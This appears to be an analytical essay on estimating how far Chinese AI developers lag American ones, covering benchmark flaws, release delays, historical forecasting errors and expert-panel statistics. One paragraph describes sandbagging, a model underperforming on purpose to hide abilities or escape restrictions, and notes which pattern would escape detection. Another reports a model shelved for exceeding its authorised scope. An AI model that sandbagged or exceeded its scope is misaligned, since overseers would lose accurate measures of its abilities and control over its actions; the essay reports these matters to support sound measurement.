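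Leaked answers alone would have to be very common to have such an effect. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks on a benchmark, all equally difficult, and a fraction q of them has leaked. If the model always solves the leaked tasks, its score is

0.5 + 0.5q

If 10% of the tasks leaked, a model's score would rise from 50% to 55%, a gain of about 35 points on CAISI's scale, or three weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace. About 55% of the tasks would have to leak to cut an eight-month lag to four months. Training on similar tasks is a more plausible cause of a change that large, because it can raise the score on every task.

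In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 solved 74% of the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% of the private PortBench, which could mean that it was trained on SWE-Bench problems. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a similar gap, solving 73% and 41%, while GPT-5.5 solved 81% and 78%. PortBench may therefore be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones, whether or not anyone trained on SWE-Bench.

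The private benchmarks also have flaws. All three reasoning tests in the 17-benchmark comparison were private, so the longer lag could be due to the type of task. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and many developers' models have processed the semi-private ARC-AGI tasks during testing. If this helped the closed models, they crossed thresholds too early, which makes the lag look longer than it is. To protect private questions, testers also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the score unnoticed.

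Faulty tasks distort the measured time lag between two developers less than they distort the scores. If 10% of the tasks on a benchmark have no correct solution, every model loses a tenth of its score, but the leader's older models took the same test, so the date when the leader reached the follower's current level stays the same. The lag becomes unreliable near the maximum score, because a model that solves every valid task gets 90%, and so does every better model. A follower that reaches 90% seems to have caught up even if the leader is still ahead, and a tester who believes that 100% is possible may not realise that the benchmark has stopped measuring progress.

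Some faults in a test lower one side's scores more than the other's. For example, an automatic marker may reject a correct program because the marker's author expected a different solution, which penalises whichever model solves problems in less conventional ways.

### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on the software that feeds it the task, runs its tools and stores its earlier work. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for the model on the same day. It got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a task. That 37-point difference is larger than the 33-point difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series.

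The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because other developers' models can run with the same software. That figure is right for comparing models, but 99.9% is a better measure of what OpenAI's finished product can do, since customers can use those features too. For judging which country leads, the most informative comparison might be between each country's best model with its best software, but testers seldom know how to get the best performance from a rival's model.

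CAISI gave every model the same software and a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's matches between open and closed models stayed the same when it raised its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task. AISI did not look for the settings that best suited the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The wording of a prompt can change which of two closely matched models scores higher. In its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 were about 2 points apart on those tests.

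A model could also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might recognise a test and underperform because it was trained to avoid showing dangerous abilities, or because its developer trained it to underperform on tests to escape restrictions. Sandbagging makes the lag look too long if the follower does it and too short if the leader does. Item response theory can help detect some cases, because a model that solves hard tasks should rarely fail easy ones. It would not catch a model that deliberately failed only the hard tasks, because its results would look like a weaker model's.

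Refusals have the same effect on scores but are easier to see. DeepSeek V4 occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off so that filters wouldn't hide what the models could do.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Testers usually date a model by its release, but its developer may have had it for months. Suppose that the leader first builds a model of a certain ability at time t and releases it after a delay of a months. The follower reaches the same ability at t + L, where L is the true lag, and releases its model after b months. Outsiders see the release dates, t + a and t + L + b, so

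observed lag = L + b − a

The observed lag is the true lag plus the follower's delay minus the leader's, so equal delays cancel out. If the true lag is 6 months, the follower waits 1 month and the leader waits 4, outsiders see a lag of 3 months.

A change in the leader's release policy can therefore look like a change in its lead. If the leader in this example cut its release delay from 4 months to 2, the observed lag would rise from 3 months to 5, even though neither side had become better at building AI. If the leader instead spent longer on safety testing, the follower would seem to catch up.

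Outsiders can rarely correct for this, because they don't know the delays. Suppose they observe a lag of 4 months, and think the leader waits 1 to 5 months and the follower 0 to 2. The true lag could then be from 3 to 9 months. That range is wider than the difference between Epoch's and CAISI's estimates.

Leading developers held back or restricted several models in 2026:

- Google DeepMind had an unreleased system called AI co-mathematician in May, which appears in Epoch AI's data without a score.
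- OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.
- OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October that came from a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported.
- Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September, according to Business Today (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

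If a developer never releases a model, the delay ends when it releases another one that is at least as capable. Withholding a model therefore hardly affects the observed lag if such a successor comes out a month later. The mathematics papers show that outsiders can sometimes judge an unreleased model by its work, but OpenAI chose which results to publish, so outsiders can't tell how often the model failed.

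Followers also delay their releases. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Measuring the lag of open-weight models from the date their weights are published would add up to 11 days in this case.

How capable a restricted model is also depends on who is using it. The American models in CAISI's cyber tests ran without the outer safeguards that come with the public versions. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 in its ordinary form never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove any refusals it has. For an attacker with no special access to the American models, the gap between them and GLM-5.2 may therefore be much smaller than the tests suggest, or there may be no gap.

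## Past estimates checked against what happened

Estimates of who leads are hard to check when they first appear, but some older ones can now be compared with what happened. The cases below run from the first Soviet atomic bomb to a 2018 forecast about Chinese AI. We can't estimate an error rate from them, because they are a selection and famous mistakes are easier to find than estimates that turned out right.

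Raters can misjudge where a rival stands now, how fast the gap is changing, or which subfields will matter later. Errors about the present and about the direction add up over time. If a follower's lag is d months and changes by v months a year, its lag in h years will be

d + hv

If raters misjudge the present lag, d, by 3 months and its rate of change, v, by 3 months a year, their five-year forecast can be off by 18 months. Even a perfect forecast of the lag is of little use if the subfield no longer matters by then.

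### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris, and scientists then dated the explosion to within a few days (Burr, 2009). Few estimates of a rival's ability can be checked against such a precise outcome.

The forecasts came from nuclear physicists and engineers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), many of whom had worked on America's wartime bomb project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates from 1946 onwards. The CIA worked on the July 1949 estimate in a joint committee with the armed forces, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

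| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date | Time from the test to the "earliest" date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given | 4 months |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but before 1953 "doubtful" | 16 months |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |

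The Soviets exploded their first bomb before the earliest date in every range the analysts gave. In December 1947 the analysts were "almost certain" that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1951. Steury remarks that further analysis made the estimates more precise but less accurate. According to Burr, the CIA repeated the mid-1953 date as late as 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion.

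The size of the error depends on which date one scores. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months", which is roughly true of mid-1950. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, which was wrong by nearly four years. Mid-1953 is the fairer date to score, because Hillenkoetter had described mid-1950 as only "remotely possible" in his July 1948 memorandum to the president, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

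The largest cause of the error was probably that the analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, containing 50% or more uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and believed that Western export restrictions were holding back ore-processing equipment. They didn't know that the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

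The CIA also had evidence that pointed the other way. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947, the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium suggested two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed this because their figures for Soviet ore could not support a project of that size.

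The analysts used an old estimate of reserves to reject new evidence about production. Steury suggests that scientists who were used to hard data may have distrusted information from spies. An estimate of Chinese AI based on the supply of advanced chips could fail in the same way if the analyst missed smuggled chips or underestimated domestic production.

The analysts also used the American bomb project as a timetable. They assumed that in June 1947 the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the CIA called the "absolute lower limit".

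This timetable got the pace almost exactly right. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test came 32 months later. The January 1950 date was late mainly because the analysts began their count about five months too late. Steury still considers the timetable a poor guide because it made no allowance for Soviet spying, German scientists, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. Its accuracy was partly luck, since spying saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr, while poor ore and a war-damaged economy must have slowed them.

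In July 1949 the estimate was still wrong, despite better evidence. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department, in a covering note to the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's report, described it as the first to replace educated guesses with reliable intelligence. The committee had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of two materials that could control the reaction in a plutonium reactor. It estimated that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The other material was graphite, and the committee had not heard even "low grade rumors" of Soviet production. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* points out that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

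The committee did not rule out graphite, and it kept mid-1950 as the earliest date partly because the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. But it had much better evidence about the method the Soviets did not use for their first bomb. Arneson explained that military planners wanted to be safe, so the committee had assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The committee chose this assumption to make its estimate early, but the date was still too late.

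British intelligence forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, also mainly because of uranium. By 1949 the British and American governments were jointly estimating the Soviet ore supply, so their forecasts were not fully independent.

### Soviet computers, component by component

The CIA seems to have done better with Soviet computers. Its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered equivalent civilian products. This gives a time lag in the strict sense, and the lag varied greatly between components. The supercomputer figure below is based on the report's dates for the first commercial American model (1976) and the earliest year the agency expected a Soviet equivalent (1985).

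| Component | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Magnetic core memory | About 5 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reported that Western experts generally put Soviet information technology five to ten years behind, or more. That range fits disks but overstates the lag in memory chips, so a general figure would have misled anyone deciding which components to withhold from the Soviet Union.

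Later evidence broadly supports the CIA's component ratings. The Soviet Elbrus-2, which was about as fast as the first American supercomputer, was ready in the mid-1980s, close to the date the CIA expected. When the country opened after 1991, no hidden generation of advanced computers emerged, and Russian buyers soon turned to imported machines. The imports are weaker evidence because they also reflect price, reliability and the collapse of state orders. They can't show whether the lag in microprocessors had been four years or six.

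The analysts had an easier task than their predecessors in the 1940s because they could study products. They found more than 50 types of memory chip in Soviet catalogues and publications, and an American company had examined a Soviet microprocessor in 1978. Many Soviet chips were also adapted from American designs, which made them easy to match. The Soviet version of Intel's 8086, for example, came out six years after the original. The CIA's riskiest assumption was that civilian computers were a good guide to military ones, which the Soviets had most reason to hide.

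First delivery dates also left out quantity and quality, and the CIA thought including them would add at least several years to the lag. For example, in 1976 a Japanese company handed the Soviets a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a type that resists radiation. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, under 5% of its capacity. The CIA's source blamed poor Soviet metals.

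The CIA expected the American lead to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s. In the late 1970s, according to Time, Western experts had put the Soviet lag at three to ten years and said it wasn't shrinking. The range in 1985 was almost the same. Even with a steady lag, the performance gap grew fast, because memory chip capacity was quadrupling about every three years.

The agency also saw about an even chance of a major Soviet breakthrough in a field such as optical computing or optical storage, which might let the Soviets overcome some of their weaknesses. No breakthrough of that importance came. A single outcome, either way, is almost no evidence of how good an even-odds forecast was.

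### Flat-panel displays and memory chips

In 1995, Japan had a substantial lead in making flat-panel displays. Japanese companies held 95% of the market for active matrix liquid crystal displays (AMLCDs), the most advanced type in notebook computers. Since 1991, they had raised the share of usable screens from 5% to nearly 80%. But American companies were catching up in production equipment, and the White House expected that they would "probably achieve technological parity with Japan by the turn of the century" if they were to "pursue large scale AMLCD production either independently or through the National Display Initiative".

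The forecast depended on large-scale production in the United States, which never happened. The leading American manufacturer, OIS Optical Imaging Systems, closed in 1998, and mass production spread from Japan to South Korea and Taiwan. The United States did not reach parity in making displays by 2000, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because nobody can know what large-scale production would have achieved.

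Policymakers also needed to know how likely the condition was. Let p be the chance that American companies produce at scale, a the chance of parity if they do, and b the chance of parity if they don't. The overall chance of parity is

pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose that "probably" means a 70% chance of parity if large-scale production happens, that such production has a 20% chance, and that parity without it has a 5% chance. The overall chance of parity is then only 18%. A reader who forgot the "if" would have estimated 70%, which is far too optimistic.

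The White House's observation about equipment proved more accurate. The American company Applied Materials became a leading supplier of machines to Asian display factories, so the United States kept a strong position in equipment while it had almost no share in another part of the industry.

A forecast that Japan would dominate memory chips had failed by 1995, when the White House found Japanese, South Korean, European and American companies about equal. A few years earlier, Japan had seemed likely to turn its large market share into a strong technical lead, and JTEC's panels had counted memory chips among its strengths. South Korea had concentrated government and industry efforts on these chips, and companies in different countries were sharing the cost of development. Hitachi was working with Texas Instruments, for example, and IBM with Siemens and Toshiba.

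The White House thought these alliances "should keep DRAM technology roughly equal in all major geographic regions" (DRAM is the standard type of memory chip). That forecast failed too, though it took longer. Qimonda, the successor to Siemens' memory business, became insolvent in 2009. Elpida, the last large Japanese DRAM maker, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it. Two South Korean companies and Micron then dominated the market. Forecasters had wrongly assumed first that Japan's rise would continue and then that the parity that followed would last.

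Expectations of Japanese dominance went well beyond memory chips. Gamota found a common belief in JTEC's reports that Japan would dominate more and more high-technology markets if current trends continued. A few years later, the National Research Council's *U.S.-Japan Technology and Competitiveness Trends in Key Industries* (1997) described an American recovery in cars, chip-making equipment and information industries, though it still called Japanese companies major competitors.

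The panels' ratings of Japanese products may well have been accurate at the time, since a strong country can later lose ground. The engineers on the panels had toured Japanese laboratories, but that gave them no special ability to predict exchange rates or oil prices, which also affected the outcome. The National Research Council credited part of the American recovery in cars to a stronger yen, which made Japanese exports more expensive, and to moderate oil prices, which increased demand for the larger vehicles that American companies made.

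A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. The National Research Council thought that better cooperation among companies and with the government had played a major part in the recovery of the chip-making equipment industry. If fear of Japan encouraged that cooperation, the forecast of Japanese dominance failed partly because people believed it. Scoring the forecast as a mistake would then be unfair to the raters, but scoring it as a success would let them claim credit whenever a disaster they predicted didn't happen.

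### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build, within about ten years, computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. The engineers based their work on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answer from them. They also designed special machines that could carry out many steps of this reasoning at once.

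Edward Feigenbaum, who later chaired the American panel on knowledge-based systems, had helped raise the alarm about Japan's Fifth Generation project. *The Fifth Generation*, his 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, presented the project as a serious challenge to American leadership in computing. The American panel of 1987 then devoted nearly all its attention to the project, in effect judging it the part of Japanese computing most worth watching.

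By the second computing study, in 1990, the panel could discuss the project's failures as well as its successes. Gamota reported soon afterwards that many people considered the project a disappointment. He accepted that it had missed some of its goals, but thought it had taught the Japanese much that they would need for the next stage of advanced computing.

The project produced working parallel computers and new programming languages. Its main bet failed because ordinary computers became fast and cheap enough to leave little demand for special reasoning machines, and logic programming did not become the main way to build AI. People who expected a Japanese lead had paid too much attention to the government's goals, which were not evidence that Japan's engineers could meet them or that anyone would need the results.

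MITI's next choice of subjects looks much better in hindsight. Its ten-year Real World Computing programme covered optical computing, massively parallel processing and neural systems. Today's frontier models are neural networks that run on thousands of processors in parallel, so MITI picked two of the right subjects about twenty years before they transformed AI. Japan still didn't become the leader in AI. In the Korean ratings for 2022, it was on average further behind the United States than China, Europe or South Korea were.

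### Expert systems, fuzzy logic and neural networks

American assessments of the early 1990s focused mostly on the kinds of AI that were selling. The Department of Commerce's 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimated the 1993 North American market at $350 million for expert systems, $150 million for neural networks and fuzzy logic together, and $64 million for natural language systems, which included speech recognition. Weighting these three groups by sales would have given expert systems 62% of the weight and natural language 11%.

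Those weights were a poor guide to the future of AI, though they would have been sensible for a company deciding what to buy in 1993. Neural networks became the main method in AI after 2012, when one from the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Ten years later, ChatGPT made natural language the most visible use of AI. Expert systems and fuzzy logic remained useful in some products, but a lead in either had little effect on which country would build the best general models.

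The department called fuzzy logic "the latest rage" but noted that sales were still small. It expected neural networks to grow fast over the next decade and "perhaps overtake" expert systems. It was right about the direction of neural networks, but their breakthrough took 18 years, so a government that followed the forecast might have given up on them before they succeeded.

Feigenbaum's panel could also have been right that Japan and the United States were equal in the quality of their expert-system applications. But it would have been a mistake to treat that result as a forecast of who would lead in AI.

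### Kai-Fu Lee's four kinds of AI

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee divided 100 points between the United States and China for each of four kinds of AI and forecast how the balance would change in five years. Lee had run Google's business in China and then founded a venture capital firm that invested in Chinese AI companies.

| Kind of AI | Examples | United States–China, 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
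|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending videos and products | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Assessing loans and insurance claims | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | Recognising faces and speech | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | Self-driving cars, drones and robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

The points have no unit, so nobody can say exactly what China would have needed to achieve by 2023 for a score of 60 to be right. The forecasts are still specific enough for a rough comparison with what happened.

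Lee's forecast for internet AI was partly right. TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance and uses AI to recommend videos, passed a billion users in 2021, but American companies ran most of the other large social networks outside China. In perception AI, China's wide use of face recognition fits his forecast, though it is better evidence of deployment than of the technology's quality. American companies probably kept their lead in business AI, as he expected, but it is hard to tell whether the balance was 70–30 or 90–10.

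The rating for autonomous AI depends most on the choice of measure. By 2023, American and Chinese companies were both running driverless taxis, which supports the idea that China had partly caught up. But in 2026, Chan still considered Waymo and Tesla the leaders in autonomous driving, and SCSP rated the contest even only because of China's industrial capacity and national strategy. It is therefore reasonable to rate the two countries' industries as even, but doubtful that their self-driving cars are equally good.

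The largest change was in general-purpose language models, which Lee did not rate separately. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, within his five-year period, these models became the main area of competition between the United States and China. Lee had argued that AI was moving from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which China's data, engineers and entrepreneurs would count for more than elite research. But new research still gave the United States a lead in language models, although Chinese laboratories followed quickly.

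### How lists of subfields age

The Department of Commerce's list of 22 areas of AI mixed tasks with methods. People still want AI to do the tasks, such as speech recognition, vision, robotics, theorem proving and automatic programming, whichever method it uses. Among the methods, expert systems, fuzzy logic and logic programming each lost importance when another approach proved better at the same tasks, while neural networks and machine learning became far more important. A task therefore usually keeps some value, even though the importance of a method can change greatly within a few years.

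Computer hardware shows the same pattern. The CIA's 1985 assessment had sections on magnetic cores, plated wire and magnetic bubbles, all ways to store data. The Japanese company that supplied the factory in Yerevan stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed the factory over. Plated wire still mattered in a few places, and nine of 17 American space computers on a 1982 list used it for main memory. But a country that caught up in plated wire would have gained little in computing as a whole, where semiconductor chips were taking over. A rating of "computer memory", measured by capacity, speed and cost, would have stayed relevant through that change.

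Lists of tasks can also become outdated, because raters may leave out tasks that no system can yet do well. Lee's categories were mostly tasks and industries, and none clearly fit a model that could write an essay, fix a program and answer a legal question. The Department of Commerce's much older list came closer because it included natural language processing and "general problem solving", a goal AI researchers had pursued since the 1950s with little commercial success by 1994.

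## Agreement and error among expert raters

Experts can agree and all be wrong. American and British analysts both expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, mainly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. Adding analysts who used the same figures would have made the forecast look more certain without correcting it.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose that k experts each estimate how many months one AI developer lags behind another. Expert i's rating is

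xᵢ = T + s + eᵢ

Here T is the true lag, s is the shared error and eᵢ is the individual error of expert i. Shared error might come from a misleading news story that all the experts read, or an unreleased model that none of them knows about. Individual error might come from one expert's pessimism, or the few tasks on which that expert happened to try the models.

If the individual errors are independent of each other and average zero, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

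σ_shared² + σ_individual²/k

The next table assumes a typical shared error of 4 months and a typical individual error of 6 months. The last column shows the margin of error the organisers would calculate from the spread of the answers.

| Raters | Typical error of the average | Margin suggested by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 months | None |
| 10 | 4.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 100 | 4.0 months | 0.6 months |

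Increasing the panel from one rater to 10 reduces the error by 2.8 months, but increasing it from 10 to 100 reduces the error by only another 0.4 months. The margin of error calculated from the spread of answers keeps shrinking, because the spread doesn't reflect the error that raters share. A panel of 100 would therefore seem accurate to within about three weeks when its typical error was four months.

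Organisers often report a panel's reliability instead of a margin. The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that raters have in common, as opposed to the part that is particular to each rater. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

k·r/(1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0.3, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81. But reliable ratings can still be inaccurate. If every expert overestimated every developer's lag by 4 months, reliability would be the same, because the differences between developers wouldn't change.

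Error that raters share increases reliability if it varies between developers. Suppose that experts score many developers, and that the scores have a variance of 100, of which 70 is individual error and 30 is common to all raters. If the 30 is entirely due to real differences in ability, the average of ten raters has a variance of 30 + 7, or 37, and 81% of it reflects ability. If half of the 30 comes from reputations unrelated to ability, 15/37, or 41%, reflects ability. The reliability formula gives 0.81 in both cases.

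### How far researchers agree about papers

NeurIPS, the AI conference, has twice tested how much researchers agree about each other's work by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 experiment, which they had run, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

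| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| The same, if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

For 24 papers in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions, though each was unanimous. Someone who saw only one committee's decision would have had no reason to doubt it.

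Some of the disagreement was less serious than it looked. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the committees' chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. Some authors replied only to the committee that had given their paper higher scores, which may have pushed the two decisions further apart.

Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of the 2014 scores into 1.28 for quality as all reviewers saw it, 0.24 for how strict each reviewer was, and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for strictness, about half of the remaining variance was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. The correlation r between two reviewers' scores is therefore about 0.5, so the average scores of two committees of three independent reviewers should have correlated at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. One possible explanation is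 that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, in which case some of the "quality" they agreed on was a shared error.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked the scores against citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and any correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are similar. But the 2021 committees also disagreed most about the best work, choosing 29 and 25 papers for special presentation with only 3 in common. If experts judge AI developers in a similar way, they can probably tell a leading laboratory from a weak one, but their ranking of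 the top three would be unreliable.

Reviewers in other fields agree no more than this. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single review. This may be an overestimate, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones, which suggests that small studies with low agreement often went unpublished. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29 for grant applications at four Norwegian funders.

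A panel can be useful even when its raters disagree. Bornmann and colleagues point out that an editor may choose a generalist and a specialist because they will notice different things. Their ratings will differ more than those of two specialists, but the average may be more accurate because the raters share fewer errors.

### From papers to laboratories and countries

Judging a paper is in some ways easier than judging a laboratory. A reviewer can read the whole paper, while an outside expert sees only what a laboratory has published or released. NeurIPS reviewers also don't see the authors' names, whereas an expert rating OpenAI knows which laboratory it is. A reviewer who can tell which of two papers is better may still not know how many months of work separate the laboratories behind them.

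Laboratories are in another respect easier to rate than single papers, because errors about individual papers can cancel out. Using data from Italy's national research assessment, *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) found that two reviewers agreed more about institutions than about single publications. If a reviewer is typically off by one grade on each paper and the errors are independent, the average for 100 papers is typically off by a tenth of a grade. But if the laboratory's reputation adds a tenth of a grade to every paper, averaging doesn't reduce that error, so it is as large as the error from the independent mistakes.

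Errors don't cancel in this way when an expert gives a laboratory a single overall score, so we can't infer from the NeurIPS results how accurate such a score is. It might be more accurate than a judgement of one paper, because the expert has followed the laboratory for years, or less accurate, because it rests on reputation.

Averaging also works less well near the top of a scale. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) cites a model of Britain's research assessment in which moderate disagreement among judges produced unstable rankings and a bias against the best departments. A likely reason is that an error can only lower the grade of work that deserves the top one. A country that deserves a 10 out of 10 would be at the same disadvantage.

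Two experts who agree about every laboratory could still disagree about a country, for example if only one of them counts Google DeepMind as British.

### Reputation and nationality

The evidence is mixed on whether an author's reputation affects expert ratings. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's stated country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who saw the authors' names were significantly more likely than those who did not to accept papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies.

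These results may differ because a famous name carries more information than a country or a university. Frontier developers also have famous names, so the conference is probably the closer comparison. But a good reputation is often deserved, and an expert who knows little about a laboratory's recent work may judge it better by relying on its record than by ignoring it. Reputation misleads experts when it is out of date or was earned in another subfield, and much of the resulting error is shared because most experts know the same reputations.

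Raters favour their own country, though usually not by much. In *Homophily in grant evaluations*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026) studied 37,073 applications to the European Research Council. They compared the scores different reviewers gave the same proposal, allowing for how generous each reviewer was in general.

| What the reviewer shared with the applicant | Added to the first project score, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
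|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 |
| Country of work only | 0.06 |
| Citizenship only | 0.08 |
| Country of work and citizenship | 0.16 |

A reviewer might have legitimate reasons to score a compatriot higher, such as preferring topics popular at home or knowing more about the compatriot's record. The effects stayed the same when Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub allowed for similar research topics and shared co-authors. Better information should make both very low and very high scores more common, but the matched reviewers gave only more high scores. Favouritism is therefore the more likely explanation.

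Journals show a similar pattern. In *Geographical Representation of Author Country among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*, Dumlao and Teplitskiy (2025) examined 60 science and engineering journals. Reviewers from the same country as a manuscript's author were about 5 percentage points more likely to review it positively than other reviewers of the same manuscript. How much this helps authors depends on how often they get a reviewer from their own country. According to an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, the chance was about 30% for authors from the United States, 27% for those from China and 14% for those from India.

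Ward and colleagues concluded that "the problem is noise, not bias", which seems to conflict with these findings. They analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers. In their most detailed model, differences between judges accounted for 61% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers and journals for 7%. Gender and the world regions of authors and judges explained less than 1%. At least one expert had recommended each paper, so the papers probably differed less in quality than a random set would.

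The findings are compatible because a bias can be real and still explain very little variance. Even if half of the European reviewers had shared both country and citizenship with the applicant, the extra 0.16 points would have explained only about 0.7% of the variance in scores.

That small share matters more as a panel grows. If individual error accounts for 61% of the variance and a bias that all raters share accounts for 1%, the bias hardly matters for a single rater. In an average of 61 raters, the two contribute equally, and in any larger panel the bias contributes more. Ward and colleagues' conclusion is therefore sound for a journal that uses two or three reviewers, but not for a survey of 1,180 experts from one country.

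### What each remedy reduces

A remedy can reduce individual error, shared error or both. The last column of this table refers to tests of paper and grant review, because there seem to be no controlled tests of ratings of who leads in AI.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Evidence from peer review |
|---|---|---|
| More raters | Individual | The benefit follows from Spearman–Brown if errors are independent |
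| Mixed nationality | Shared national bias | The bias is well documented, the remedy largely untested |
| Independent first answers | Errors that raters pass on to each other | Indirect |
| First-hand knowledge only | Shared error from reputation and the press | Mixed |
| Calibration on rivals that can be tested | Shared error that is similar for all rivals | Reviewer training has shown no clear benefit, but it is a different remedy |
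| Questions that can be scored later | None at first, but it measures both | One check against citations |

**More raters.** Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". They had between three and five on average. A survey on AI can easily reach 14 experts, so after that the organisers should spend their effort on shared error. In the example with errors of 4 and 6 months, halving the shared error would let three raters do as well as a hundred:

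√(2² + 6²/3) = 4.0 months

**Mixed nationality.** Suppose that every rater adds b points to the score of their own country, and that a fraction w of the panel is American and the rest is Chinese. The average then overstates the American lead by

bw − b(1 − w) = b(2w − 1)

An all-American panel is off by b, a three-quarters American panel by b/2, and an evenly split panel by zero. Splitting the panel evenly removes the bias only if both groups are equally biased, and it does not correct for beliefs that both groups hold. The National Academies recommended mixed panels for the same reason. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub also suggest more diverse panels, or excluding reviewers from the applicant's country, but note that researchers still need to test how well these measures work.

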